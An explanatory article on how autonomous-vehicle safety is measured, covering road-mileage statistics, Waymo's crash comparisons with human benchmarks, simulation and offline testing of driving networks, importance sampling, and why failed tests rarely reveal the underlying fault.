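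Conservative Bayesian inference requires many more miles if people die during the trial. Suppose an operator wants to show that its fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, and 43 people die in the process. Kalra and Paddock's approach requires about 5 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference, with the same 90% prior, requires 79 billion. Deaths would be very unlikely if the car were 100 times safer, so they quickly reduce the assessor's initial confidence. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers wrote that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

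### Counting disengagements

If deaths are too rare to measure, one can count something more frequent. From 2014, California required companies to report every year how often their safety drivers took over because of a technical failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) summarises the last of these reports, which cover the year to November 2025.

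Disengagement reports contain plenty of events. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, used them to criticise the robotaxi developer Nuro, whose cars went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have become worse, but the figure could also have fallen because the company moved to harder streets or told its drivers to step in sooner. A company could also improve its score by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the trial more dangerous.

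A disengagement count also gives every takeover the same weight, whether the driver prevented a death or disliked the car's position in the lane. It omits mistakes that the driver failed to notice. A downward trend is no more reliable as evidence of safety, because engineers may have fixed the common, harmless problems and left the rare, dangerous ones. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) modelled 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. Zhao and colleagues concluded in a 2020 paper that forecasts of disengagements help a company plan its testing but can't support a claim that the car is safe.

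The reports also left out much of the driving, because they excluded tests in other states and companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. The California DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but people used them to do so.

California has now dropped the requirement. The California DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report mileage, hard braking, cars that become stuck, and system failures that force a test driver to take over. The new list is better because it includes the distance driven and leaves out precautionary takeovers. But hard braking may be the right response to a child in the road, and a network that misreads a scene while all its components work normally might not count as a system failure.

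### Waymo's crash record

Driverless fleets now cover enough distance for a direct count of crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

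Three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. That is 95% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 99%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle (interval 77% to 85%) and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (79% to 85%). The table breaks down the injury crashes by type. The intervals here and in the table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exactly known.

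| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
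| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. One likely reason is that Waymo's software can do little to prevent other drivers from running into the back of its cars.

Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a 2025 article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues on the first 56.7 million driverless miles also found the largest reduction at intersections.

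### Which human drivers?

The expected numbers come from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates. From these data, Waymo uses only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo records only the miles and crashes of its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

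Finally, Waymo adjusts its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. That percentage is national and may not fit each city, but without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mostly because San Francisco's human benchmark is higher.

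Critics can also object that the average driver is too low a standard. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drive old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers or taxi drivers separately. Insurance data provide a partial check. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

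The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Another mismatch is that robotaxis sometimes drive with nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars probably don't explain much of the drop in injury crashes, because airbags go off whether or not the car has passengers, and airbag crashes fell by as much.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by American insurers, reached a similar overall result after analysing about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police.

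To reach the second figure, the researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The San Francisco result is far below Waymo's 90%, partly because it includes crashes without injuries. A single percentage for "safety" is therefore misleading unless it comes with the type of crash and the benchmark.

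No comparable analysis exists for other robotaxi companies because, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains, they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they become a smaller share of the total. The results are in the same direction as Waymo's, but a company's cars could have a favourable mix of crashes and still crash too often.

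### Deaths

Waymo has enough data to support claims about injuries and airbag crashes, and about serious injuries when all its cities are combined. Results for some narrower categories are still uncertain. For example, it had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance.

Waymo says that it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles that would show parity with human drivers if nobody had died. A single death would raise the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

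The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo itself advises against using national averages. The large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but it can't show how much lower, because fatal crashes may differ from those that cause serious injuries.

### New software, old miles

All of Waymo's figures combine miles from many software releases. The fleet has grown so fast that roughly four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 and 2026, but the software kept changing during those years too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replacing many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. The record therefore shows that Waymo has kept its fleet safe through a series of changes, but it is weaker evidence that the current release is safe.

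Strictly speaking, failure-free miles, like track runs, count only for the version that drove them, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also states. Starting from zero after every update would make road testing useless, so Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, as their earlier example required, and the developer then releases version B and wants to make the same claim for it.

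If the developer is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong evidence about A before the trial, but for B has only a comparison with A. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would need about five weeks to cover 19 million miles and ten months to cover 170 million, and developers often update their software sooner than that.

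A simple safety subsystem that stays the same through every update would also help here, since it could keep the overall failure rate steady while the networks change. Waymo has a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. But the company calls this layer "AI-based", so engineers probably can't verify it as easily as the simple subsystem that Zhao and colleagues had in mind.

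### A rare situation that always goes wrong

An average over a whole fleet can also hide a fault that always appears in one unusual situation. For example, the software might always injure someone in a particular layout of roadworks that a car meets once in 10 million miles. A company that drives California's minimum of 50,000 miles with a safety driver would have a 0.5% chance of meeting that layout. Even Waymo, whose test cars covered about 3.3 million miles in California in the 2025 reporting year, would have had only a 28% chance of meeting it in those tests.

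In 271.3 million miles, the fault would cause about 27 injury crashes. Adding these to Waymo's present record would raise its rate only from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles and reduce its advantage over human drivers from 82% to about 80%. The fleet would still be much safer than human drivers on average, but the danger to anyone working at that site would be unchanged.

To find the fault, somebody would have to notice what the crashes had in common. This is harder when the fault rarely causes a crash. For instance, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and illegal passes that injure nobody don't appear in an injury rate.

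## Can datasets and simulators stand in for the track and the road?

A road trial reveals a rare fault only if a car happens to meet the situation that triggers it. Developers can look for such faults more quickly with recordings and simulators. They can test a new network on thousands of recorded scenes without moving a car, or run a simulated car through the same awkward roadworks many times. These tests help only if the results carry over to a real vehicle, and several research groups have measured how often they do.

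### Why the size of an error can mislead

A small steering error carries a car out of its lane only if it persists. The mean absolute error on stored images doesn't show whether errors persist, because it ignores their direction. It can be the same whether the errors alternate between left and right and cancel out, or are always to the left and add up.

Whether the drift builds up also depends on how the network steers once the car is out of place. In a simple model, let e be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, b the drift that the error adds in each step, and k the share of the distance that the network corrects in each step. Then

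eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₜ + b,

and the distance levels off at b/k. For a car at 30 km/h that points 1° off course, b is about 1.5 cm per tenth of a second. With k = 0.1, the car settles 15 cm from the centre, which is harmless. With k = 0, it drifts until it leaves the lane. Ordinary recordings provide little information about k, because a human driver kept the camera near the middle of the lane.

Mistakes in perception can be harmless too. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated car that used a deep neural network to detect objects in camera images. In one run the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the simulated car still avoided it. When the researchers changed the starting positions and the speed of a pedestrian but kept every colour and car model the same,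 similar detection failures led to a rear-end collision.

Tests on recordings have a further weakness when the network plans a path. They treat the human driver's path as the only right answer, so a more dangerous plan can have a smaller error. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the human drove at 100 km/h. A plan to stay in the lane at 70 km/h is on average 18.75 metres from the recorded positions, while a plan that swerves 1.8 metres to the right and leaves the road is only 0.90 metres from them.

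Newer benchmarks for end-to-end systems count collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress instead. NAVSIM (2024) follows a planned path for a few seconds but doesn't let the network react on the way. The AlpaSim challenge, which KE:SAI announced in September 2026 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, runs a full closed loop on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. It also limits the network's memory and requires a new plan every tenth of a second, as a real car would.

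### Ninety scenarios, tested twice

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) examined how often offline and online testing disagree, using three publicly available steering networks from a 2016 competition. They described road scenes by 32 features, such as the weather, the shape of the road and the lane markings, and generated 90 scenarios that together included every possible pair of feature settings at least once.

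The researchers used each scenario for two tests. In the model-level test, which they call offline, a simulator produced images of the drive along with the correct steering angles, and they measured how far the network's angles were from the correct ones. In the system-level test, which they call online, the network steered the simulated car.

Comparing the results required a pass mark for each test. The car passed the system-level test if it stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The network passed the model-level test if its average error was below 2.5°. That limit was used because a car travelling at 30 km/h and pointing 2.5° off course moves about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

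| Network | Passed both | Passed only the model-level test | Passed only the system-level test | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda, nearly always because the network passed the model-level test but the car then strayed too far. This happened in 150 of the 194 scenarios (77%) where the networks passed the model-level test. They failed it in another 76, and the car strayed too far in all but two of those, where the road was too short for it to drift a metre. A large error on stored images is a reliable warning, but a small one is weak evidence of safe driving. In one scenario the error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

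Model-level tests could still save effort if testers knew in advance when to trust them. Ul Haq and colleagues ran more scenarios, bringing the total to more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. They used an algorithm to look for conditions under which the two tests agree. The best rule it found was right 71% of the time and applied to only one network.

The networks in this study drove poorly, failing at least 80% of their system-level tests. Better networks would pass both tests more often, so the disagreement would probably be smaller. The model-level pass mark was also generous, because a car going faster than 30 km/h drifts further in the same time. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, a stricter mark changes the numbers but leaves many disagreements.

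They also checked whether simulated images can substitute for real ones, by matching 92 simulated sequences with real footage that had similar steering angles. For Autumn and Komanda, the average errors on the two kinds of images differed by no more than 2.5° in over 95% of the pairs. For Chauffeur this was true of only 66%, and in the rest it always did worse on the simulated images, so a simulator that is good enough for testing one network can be misleading for another.

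### A model car and its digital copy

Ul Haq and colleagues did all their driving in simulation. To find out what changes on a physical car, Stocco and colleagues drove a 1:16 scale car around an 11-metre track and built a simulated copy of the car, its camera, the track and the room. They trained three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and a smaller one called Epoch, separately for each environment. All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

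During these laps, the steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths differed significantly. The physical car made sharper turns and corrected its course more often. A tester who looked only at the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator reproduced the real driving.

The researchers then distorted the camera images while the cars were driving. They used 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths each, and drove one lap with each combination. The table shows the total number of laps, across the three networks, in which the car left the track and didn't get back.

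| Distortion | Laps in each environment | Simulated car left for good | Physical car left for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 6 | 8 |

The physical car left the track for good in 67% of laps, and the simulated car in 53%. Blur and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation account for almost all of the difference. Individual laps can differ even when the totals are similar. The outcome was equally severe in both environments for 58% of the 285 combinations, worse on the physical car for 27%, and worse in simulation for 15%.

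Deliberate attacks, by contrast, caused more failures in simulation than on the physical car. Each attack added a fixed pattern, calculated from the network and its training images, to the camera images to push the steering to one side. The simulated car failed in 32 of 36 laps and the physical car in 22, and no attack had a worse outcome on the physical car than in simulation. With Chauffeur, the physical car completed all 12 laps.

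Stocco and colleagues suspect that their simulator left out important details. Real images contain noise and sudden changes of light, the wheels respond with a delay, and the car's speed depends on the floor and the battery. Any of these could make a distorted image harder to cope with. But an attack relies on precise pixel values, so real camera noise may weaken it.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers trained separate networks for the two environments, so some of the difference may come from the networks. With only one lap per combination, it is also unclear how often the same car would have had a different result on a second attempt. And a test of a toy car at 5 km/h on an empty track can't show how large the gap would be for a full-sized car in traffic.

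Even so, the experiment shows why physical tests are still needed after a success in simulation. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 combinations in which the simulated car completed its lap. Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose which combinations to repeat with the physical car. They switched off random neurons in the network, recalculated the steering angle several times and used the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Repeating only the half with the highest uncertainty in simulation would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. This method requires access to the network, so it can't be used in a black-box test.

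### When two simulators disagree

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* found low agreement between two simulators, which is discouraging for testers who have no physical car and want to confirm a failure in a second simulator. Newer results are no more encouraging. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one. Detailed simulators reproduce the physics of the car, and some also generate realistic sensor data. Fast simulators use simpler equations of motion and can give the driving software the exact position of every obstacle.

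Researchers ran the same scenarios in two simulators for Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, driving systems that universities use in research vehicles. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly because the car passed in both. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, while just one did in 21.5% for Autoware Mini and 37.7% for FrenetiX, so a failure in one simulator was seldom a failure in the other. The researchers deliberately included many dangerous scenarios, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

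### Searching for a failure

A simulator's main advantage is that a program can use the results of one test to choose the next. Tuncali and colleagues at Arizona State University and Toyota built a tool for this called Sim-ATAV.

The tester first turns a requirement into a number, the safety margin. If the car must not hit anything, the margin can be

margin = min d(t) − ε,

where d(t) is the distance to the nearest object at time t, the minimum is over the whole run, and ε is a small threshold. A negative margin counts as a failure. A car that misses a pedestrian by 20 cm has a smaller margin than one that misses by two metres, although both pass, and this difference is what guides the search. For more complicated requirements, Sim-ATAV calculates the margin from a description in a formal language.

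The tester then picks the parameters that the tool may change. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* describes a scenario in which the car turns left at a junction while another car runs a red light. The tool could vary the cars' speeds, their distances from the junction and their positions in the lane. It ran the scenario, calculated the margin, changed the parameters and ran the scenario again. Its search method, simulated annealing, usually keeps a change that reduces the margin, but sometimes accepts one that increases it, so that the search doesn't get stuck among safe scenarios. The margin fell below zero after 58 simulations, which took about two hours.

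The search needs only the parameters and a recording of the resulting drive, so it works for any controller, whereas a search that follows the network's gradients requires white-box access. But the easiest crashes to find are often ones that no driver could have avoided. So for the left turn, the researchers counted only collisions that came shortly after the sensors had missed or misplaced the other car. In their 2018 experiments, they instead looked for margins close to zero, where the car narrowly avoids a collision or hits something at very low speed.

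Some features, such as the colour of a pedestrian's clothes, can't be changed in small steps. For these, Tuncali and colleagues began with a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every pair of settings. Their pedestrian scenario had about 31 billion combinations, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs. They then used simulated annealing to vary the positions and speeds in the most promising tests. With a limit of 200 simulations, this combined method came closer to a zero margin on average than random sampling did.

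A guided search doesn't always add much. In a later pedestrian scenario, 67 of the 195 tests in the covering array ended in a collision, and a search of up to 300 further simulations found only five more. Those collisions were harder to find because the search started from tests the car had passed. The failure rate was also high partly because the controller was a simple one that the researchers had written to try out their tool.

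SimFusion applies the same kind of search to a pair of simulators, one fast and one detailed. It first uses scenarios that ran in both to learn which parameter settings give the same result. During the search, it uses the fast simulator when the estimated probability of agreement is above 80%, and the detailed one otherwise. In the same amount of time, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, while using the detailed one 31% less often.

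Screening scenarios in the fast simulator misses some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the scenarios that had passed there and reran them in the detailed simulator, where 20% failed in the emergency-braking case and 16% in the highway case. They did not confirm the failures on a real car.

### How often would it fail?

A search can prove that a failure is possible in simulation, but not how common it is. The 195 tests that produced 67 collisions weren't a random sample of traffic, so they don't mean that the car would hit a third of all pedestrians. The number of failures a search finds also depends partly on chance. When Sorokin and colleagues ran the same three-hour search of the braking scenario six times in the detailed simulator, each run found between 32 and 150 failures.

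To estimate a crash rate, the tester needs to know how often each situation occurs. Let p(x) be the probability of traffic situation x on real roads, and let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. The simplest method is to draw situations at random according to p and take the average of I. If the true crash rate is r, then after N runs the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the random error as a share of r, is

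√((1 − r)/(N × r)).

For a crash that happens once in 100,000 runs, getting this down to 10% takes

N = (1 − 0.00001)/(0.1² × 0.00001) ≈ 10 million runs.

Importance sampling is a way to manage with far fewer. The tester draws situations from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous ones are more common, and then gives each crash less weight to make up for this:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

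Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 runs, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The crash rate is then one in 100,000. If the tester makes the dangerous cut-in happen in half of all runs, the tester weights each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for this. In 2,000 runs there will be about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in 100,000. The relative standard error is just under 10%. Sampling cut-ins at their natural rate would take about 10 million runs to reach the same precision.

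This works only if the tester already knows which situations are dangerous. If the car had a second fault that caused a crash in one of every 100,000 runs without a cut-in, the true crash rate would double. But the test includes only about 1,000 runs without a cut-in, so it would have a 99% chance of missing the second fault and reporting half the true rate. If the fault did show up, that one crash would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to roughly 100 times its previous value.

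### A real car in virtual traffic

Real traffic is harder to handle than a single cut-in because many vehicles make decisions every second, and importance sampling becomes inefficient if the tester changes the probabilities of too many decisions at once. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, therefore left most of the simulated traffic unchanged and made only selected vehicles, at selected moments, more likely to do something dangerous. This simplification is reasonable because about 91.5% of deaths on American roads in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

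The 2021 tests took place entirely in simulation. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware. The car drove on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic and continually adjusted the virtual vehicles' movements to the car's.

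The researchers trained a neural network to control when a virtual vehicle did something dangerous. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and is adjusted according to the rewards it receives. Because ordinary driving is almost entirely uneventful, they discarded the time steps with no risk of a crash, which made up 99.3% of the total in one comparison.

The researchers stopped testing once the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate. This took about 156 test drives on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They estimated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million, so their method was more than 100,000 times faster. Michigan Engineering (2023), the engineering school's own news site, says the method makes testing much cheaper. If the speed-up is real, a developer could repeat the measurement after every software update,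 which isn't practical by driving on public roads.

Nobody could check the track results directly, since that would take millions of ordinary test drives. The best check comes from a simulated two-lane highway, where Feng and colleagues ran 234 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary traffic. The car crashed in about one of every 6 million of these drives, and in one of every 300 in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within their margins of error. The speed-up was about 2,000-fold, much less than on the tracks.

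The method also can't test whether the car's networks would recognise a real vehicle ahead, because the other vehicles exist only in the computer and the car's cameras and laser scanners can't detect them. The track runs are still a good test of how the software plans and how the car physically responds. Feng and colleagues varied only the traffic and the road layout, not the weather.

The estimate's accuracy depends above all on the traffic model that supplies p(x). The researchers call their results unbiased in the sense that they match the simulated ordinary traffic, which may differ from real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common on real roads as in the model, the true rate of crashes from cut-ins is also five times the estimate.

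The model from 2021 shows how such gaps can arise. It uses recordings made on dry Michigan highways in daylight. The simulated vehicles choose a new action once a second, independently of one another, and never brake harder than 4 m/s², about half of what a car can do in an emergency. Speeds and gaps between vehicles in the simulation closely matched the recordings, but crashes depend on rare behaviour. The recordings contained about 14,000 lane changes, so a manoeuvre that occurs in one in 10,000 lane changes would appear only once or twice.

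Dangerous manoeuvres are also harder to choose when the car under test is a black box. Feng and colleagues assumed no knowledge of how the car would react, so they used stand-in driving models to work out which manoeuvres would challenge it. If a neural network has a weakness that the stand-ins lack, such as a poor response to a harmless-looking lane change, the virtual traffic will rarely expose it. The estimated crash rate will then probably be too low, as it was for the second fault in the cut-in example.

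## Why does a failed test not reveal what went wrong inside?

A black-box test records what a car sensed and what it did. Many different internal computations could have produced the same finite record, so two controllers can behave identically in every test and still differ in an untested situation. When a controller fails, several different faults could explain the failure, and each would need a different repair.

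### Two controllers with the same record

Suppose two emergency-braking controllers each have to stop for a stationary car. Controller A brakes when the time to collision falls to 2 seconds, and controller B brakes when the distance falls to 25 metres. Both brake at 8 m/s², so a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/16 metres to stop.

A tester tries both at six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h the car needs 17 metres to stop. A starts braking at 33 metres and B at 25, so both stop in time. They also stop in time at all the lower speeds, so their pass records are identical. At 90 km/h the car needs 39 metres to stop. A starts braking at 50 metres and stops with 11 metres to spare, but B starts braking at 25 metres and hits the other car at 54 km/h.

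A tester who also measured where the braking began would notice a difference, because at 10 km/h A waits until the last 5.6 metres. But better measurements don't remove the problem. Let v₁ to v₆ be the six test speeds, and let controller C start braking at the distance

D(v) = 2v − c(v − v₁)(v − v₂)(v − v₃)(v − v₄)(v − v₅)(v − v₆),

where 2v is A's braking distance and c is a constant. At each test speed one of the brackets is zero, so C brakes exactly where A does. If c has the value that makes C brake 25 metres later than A at 90 km/h, the two never differ by more than about 2 centimetres between 10 and 60 km/h. Euro NCAP's instruments, which measure positions to within 3 centimetres, might not detect that. Every other value of c gives another controller with the same test results, and a seventh test speed only adds a seventh bracket.

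Each test rules out the controllers that would have failed it. An engineer could also dismiss C because no sensible braking rule looks like that, but this relies on knowledge of the design, which the six runs don't provide. Engineers have little such knowledge about a deep neural network. The network also responds to thousands of pixel values rather than one speed, so its behavior can vary in far more ways between one tested image and the next.

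### One collision, three faults

Suppose a car with an unknown controller approaches at 90 km/h, starts braking at 25 metres and hits the stationary car. Controller B would do this, but so would controller A if its camera network detected cars only within 25 metres, or if the brakes responded a second late, because the car covers 25 metres in that second.

| Fault | Braking starts, at 90 km/h | Braking starts, at 22.5 km/h | Repair |
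|---|---|---|---|
| The rule uses a fixed distance | 25 m | 25 m | Change the rule |
| The network detects cars only within 25 m | 25 m | 12.5 m | Retrain the network or add a sensor |
| The brakes respond a second late | 25 m | 6.3 m | Remove the delay |

An engineer who guesses wrong about the cause may spend months retraining a camera network that worked perfectly. In this example, one more run at 22.5 km/h would identify the fault. This works only because we have a list of three possible faults and can predict the exact result of each, and a trained network doesn't come with such a list.

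### Fifty copies of one network

The example shows that controllers with the same record can differ, but not that training produces such controllers in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in real networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data, which is data the network hasn't seen but of the same kind as its training data.

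The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights. The researchers then ran the usual test on all 50 with ordinary photographs, followed by stress tests with strongly distorted photographs and pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings.

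| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much when the photographs were pixelated. If the pixelated scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of the 50 copies would get about 14% right and the best about 25%. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't help, because the correlation between ordinary and distorted scores was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Equally accurate copies also gave different answers, with any two disagreeing on 16% of the ordinary photographs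 and 51% of the pictures with unusual settings.

Most of the lost accuracy was common to all 50 copies. Pixelation lowered accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, while the seed typically changed a copy's accuracy by two or three. D'Amour and colleagues treat the shared loss and the variation between copies as separate problems. When every copy fails in the same way, the training data probably don't match the conditions of use. When only some copies fail, the training data were compatible with several solutions, and the seed led those copies to a bad one. An engineer with one network and one failed test can't tell which problem caused the failure. If retraining makes the failure disappear, the engineer still won't know why it disappeared.

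Larger networks had the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues took one already trained on 300 million images and finished its training 30 times. The results again varied by only 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but by 1.9 points on photographs with changed contrast. They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 pictures came from the new type of camera, but chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007).

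None of these networks drove a car, but carmakers also retrain their networks and change their cameras. The results are a reason not to assume that a retrained network will behave like its predecessor just because it gets the same test score.

### The brake light on the dashboard

A random seed gives each copy of a network its own quirks, but training can also teach every copy to rely on the same wrong cue. Many driving networks learn by imitation, meaning they are trained to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe an imaginary car whose camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road.

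This mistake is hard to see when the network is tested on recordings. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second. The brake light is off in the first picture and on in the other 29, so a network that brakes only when the light is on matches the driver in 29 of the 30 pictures. Its one error is in the first picture, where braking has to start. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard in the road as a hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the light.

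The dashboard is only an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simple simulated tasks, including driving a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopping robot and playing three Atari video games. For each task, they trained two sets of networks with the same design on the same demonstrations. One set also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen.

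Both sets of networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those without the extra information approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the networks given the previous action had less error on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's earlier driving experiment, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received a view of the road from above, and the other also received the car's recent positions. The network that received the positions had the smaller error on held-out data (0.834 against 0.989). But the one without them drove 1.9 times as far on the experiment's distance measure, with fewer interventions (1.30 against 2.94) and fewer collisions (3.38 against 6.49). The collision counts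 varied so widely that the difference in collisions alone would be weak evidence.

Researchers have since described several versions of the problem in driving networks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) covers the two best known. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, because a stopped car in the recordings is nearly always still stopped a moment later. In the copycat problem, a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action.

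A car with the inertia problem fails to move off when the light turns green. A car that fails to detect the green light, or that wrongly predicts a pedestrian will step out, looks the same from the outside. Removing the speed input might fix the inertia problem but would not fix the other two.

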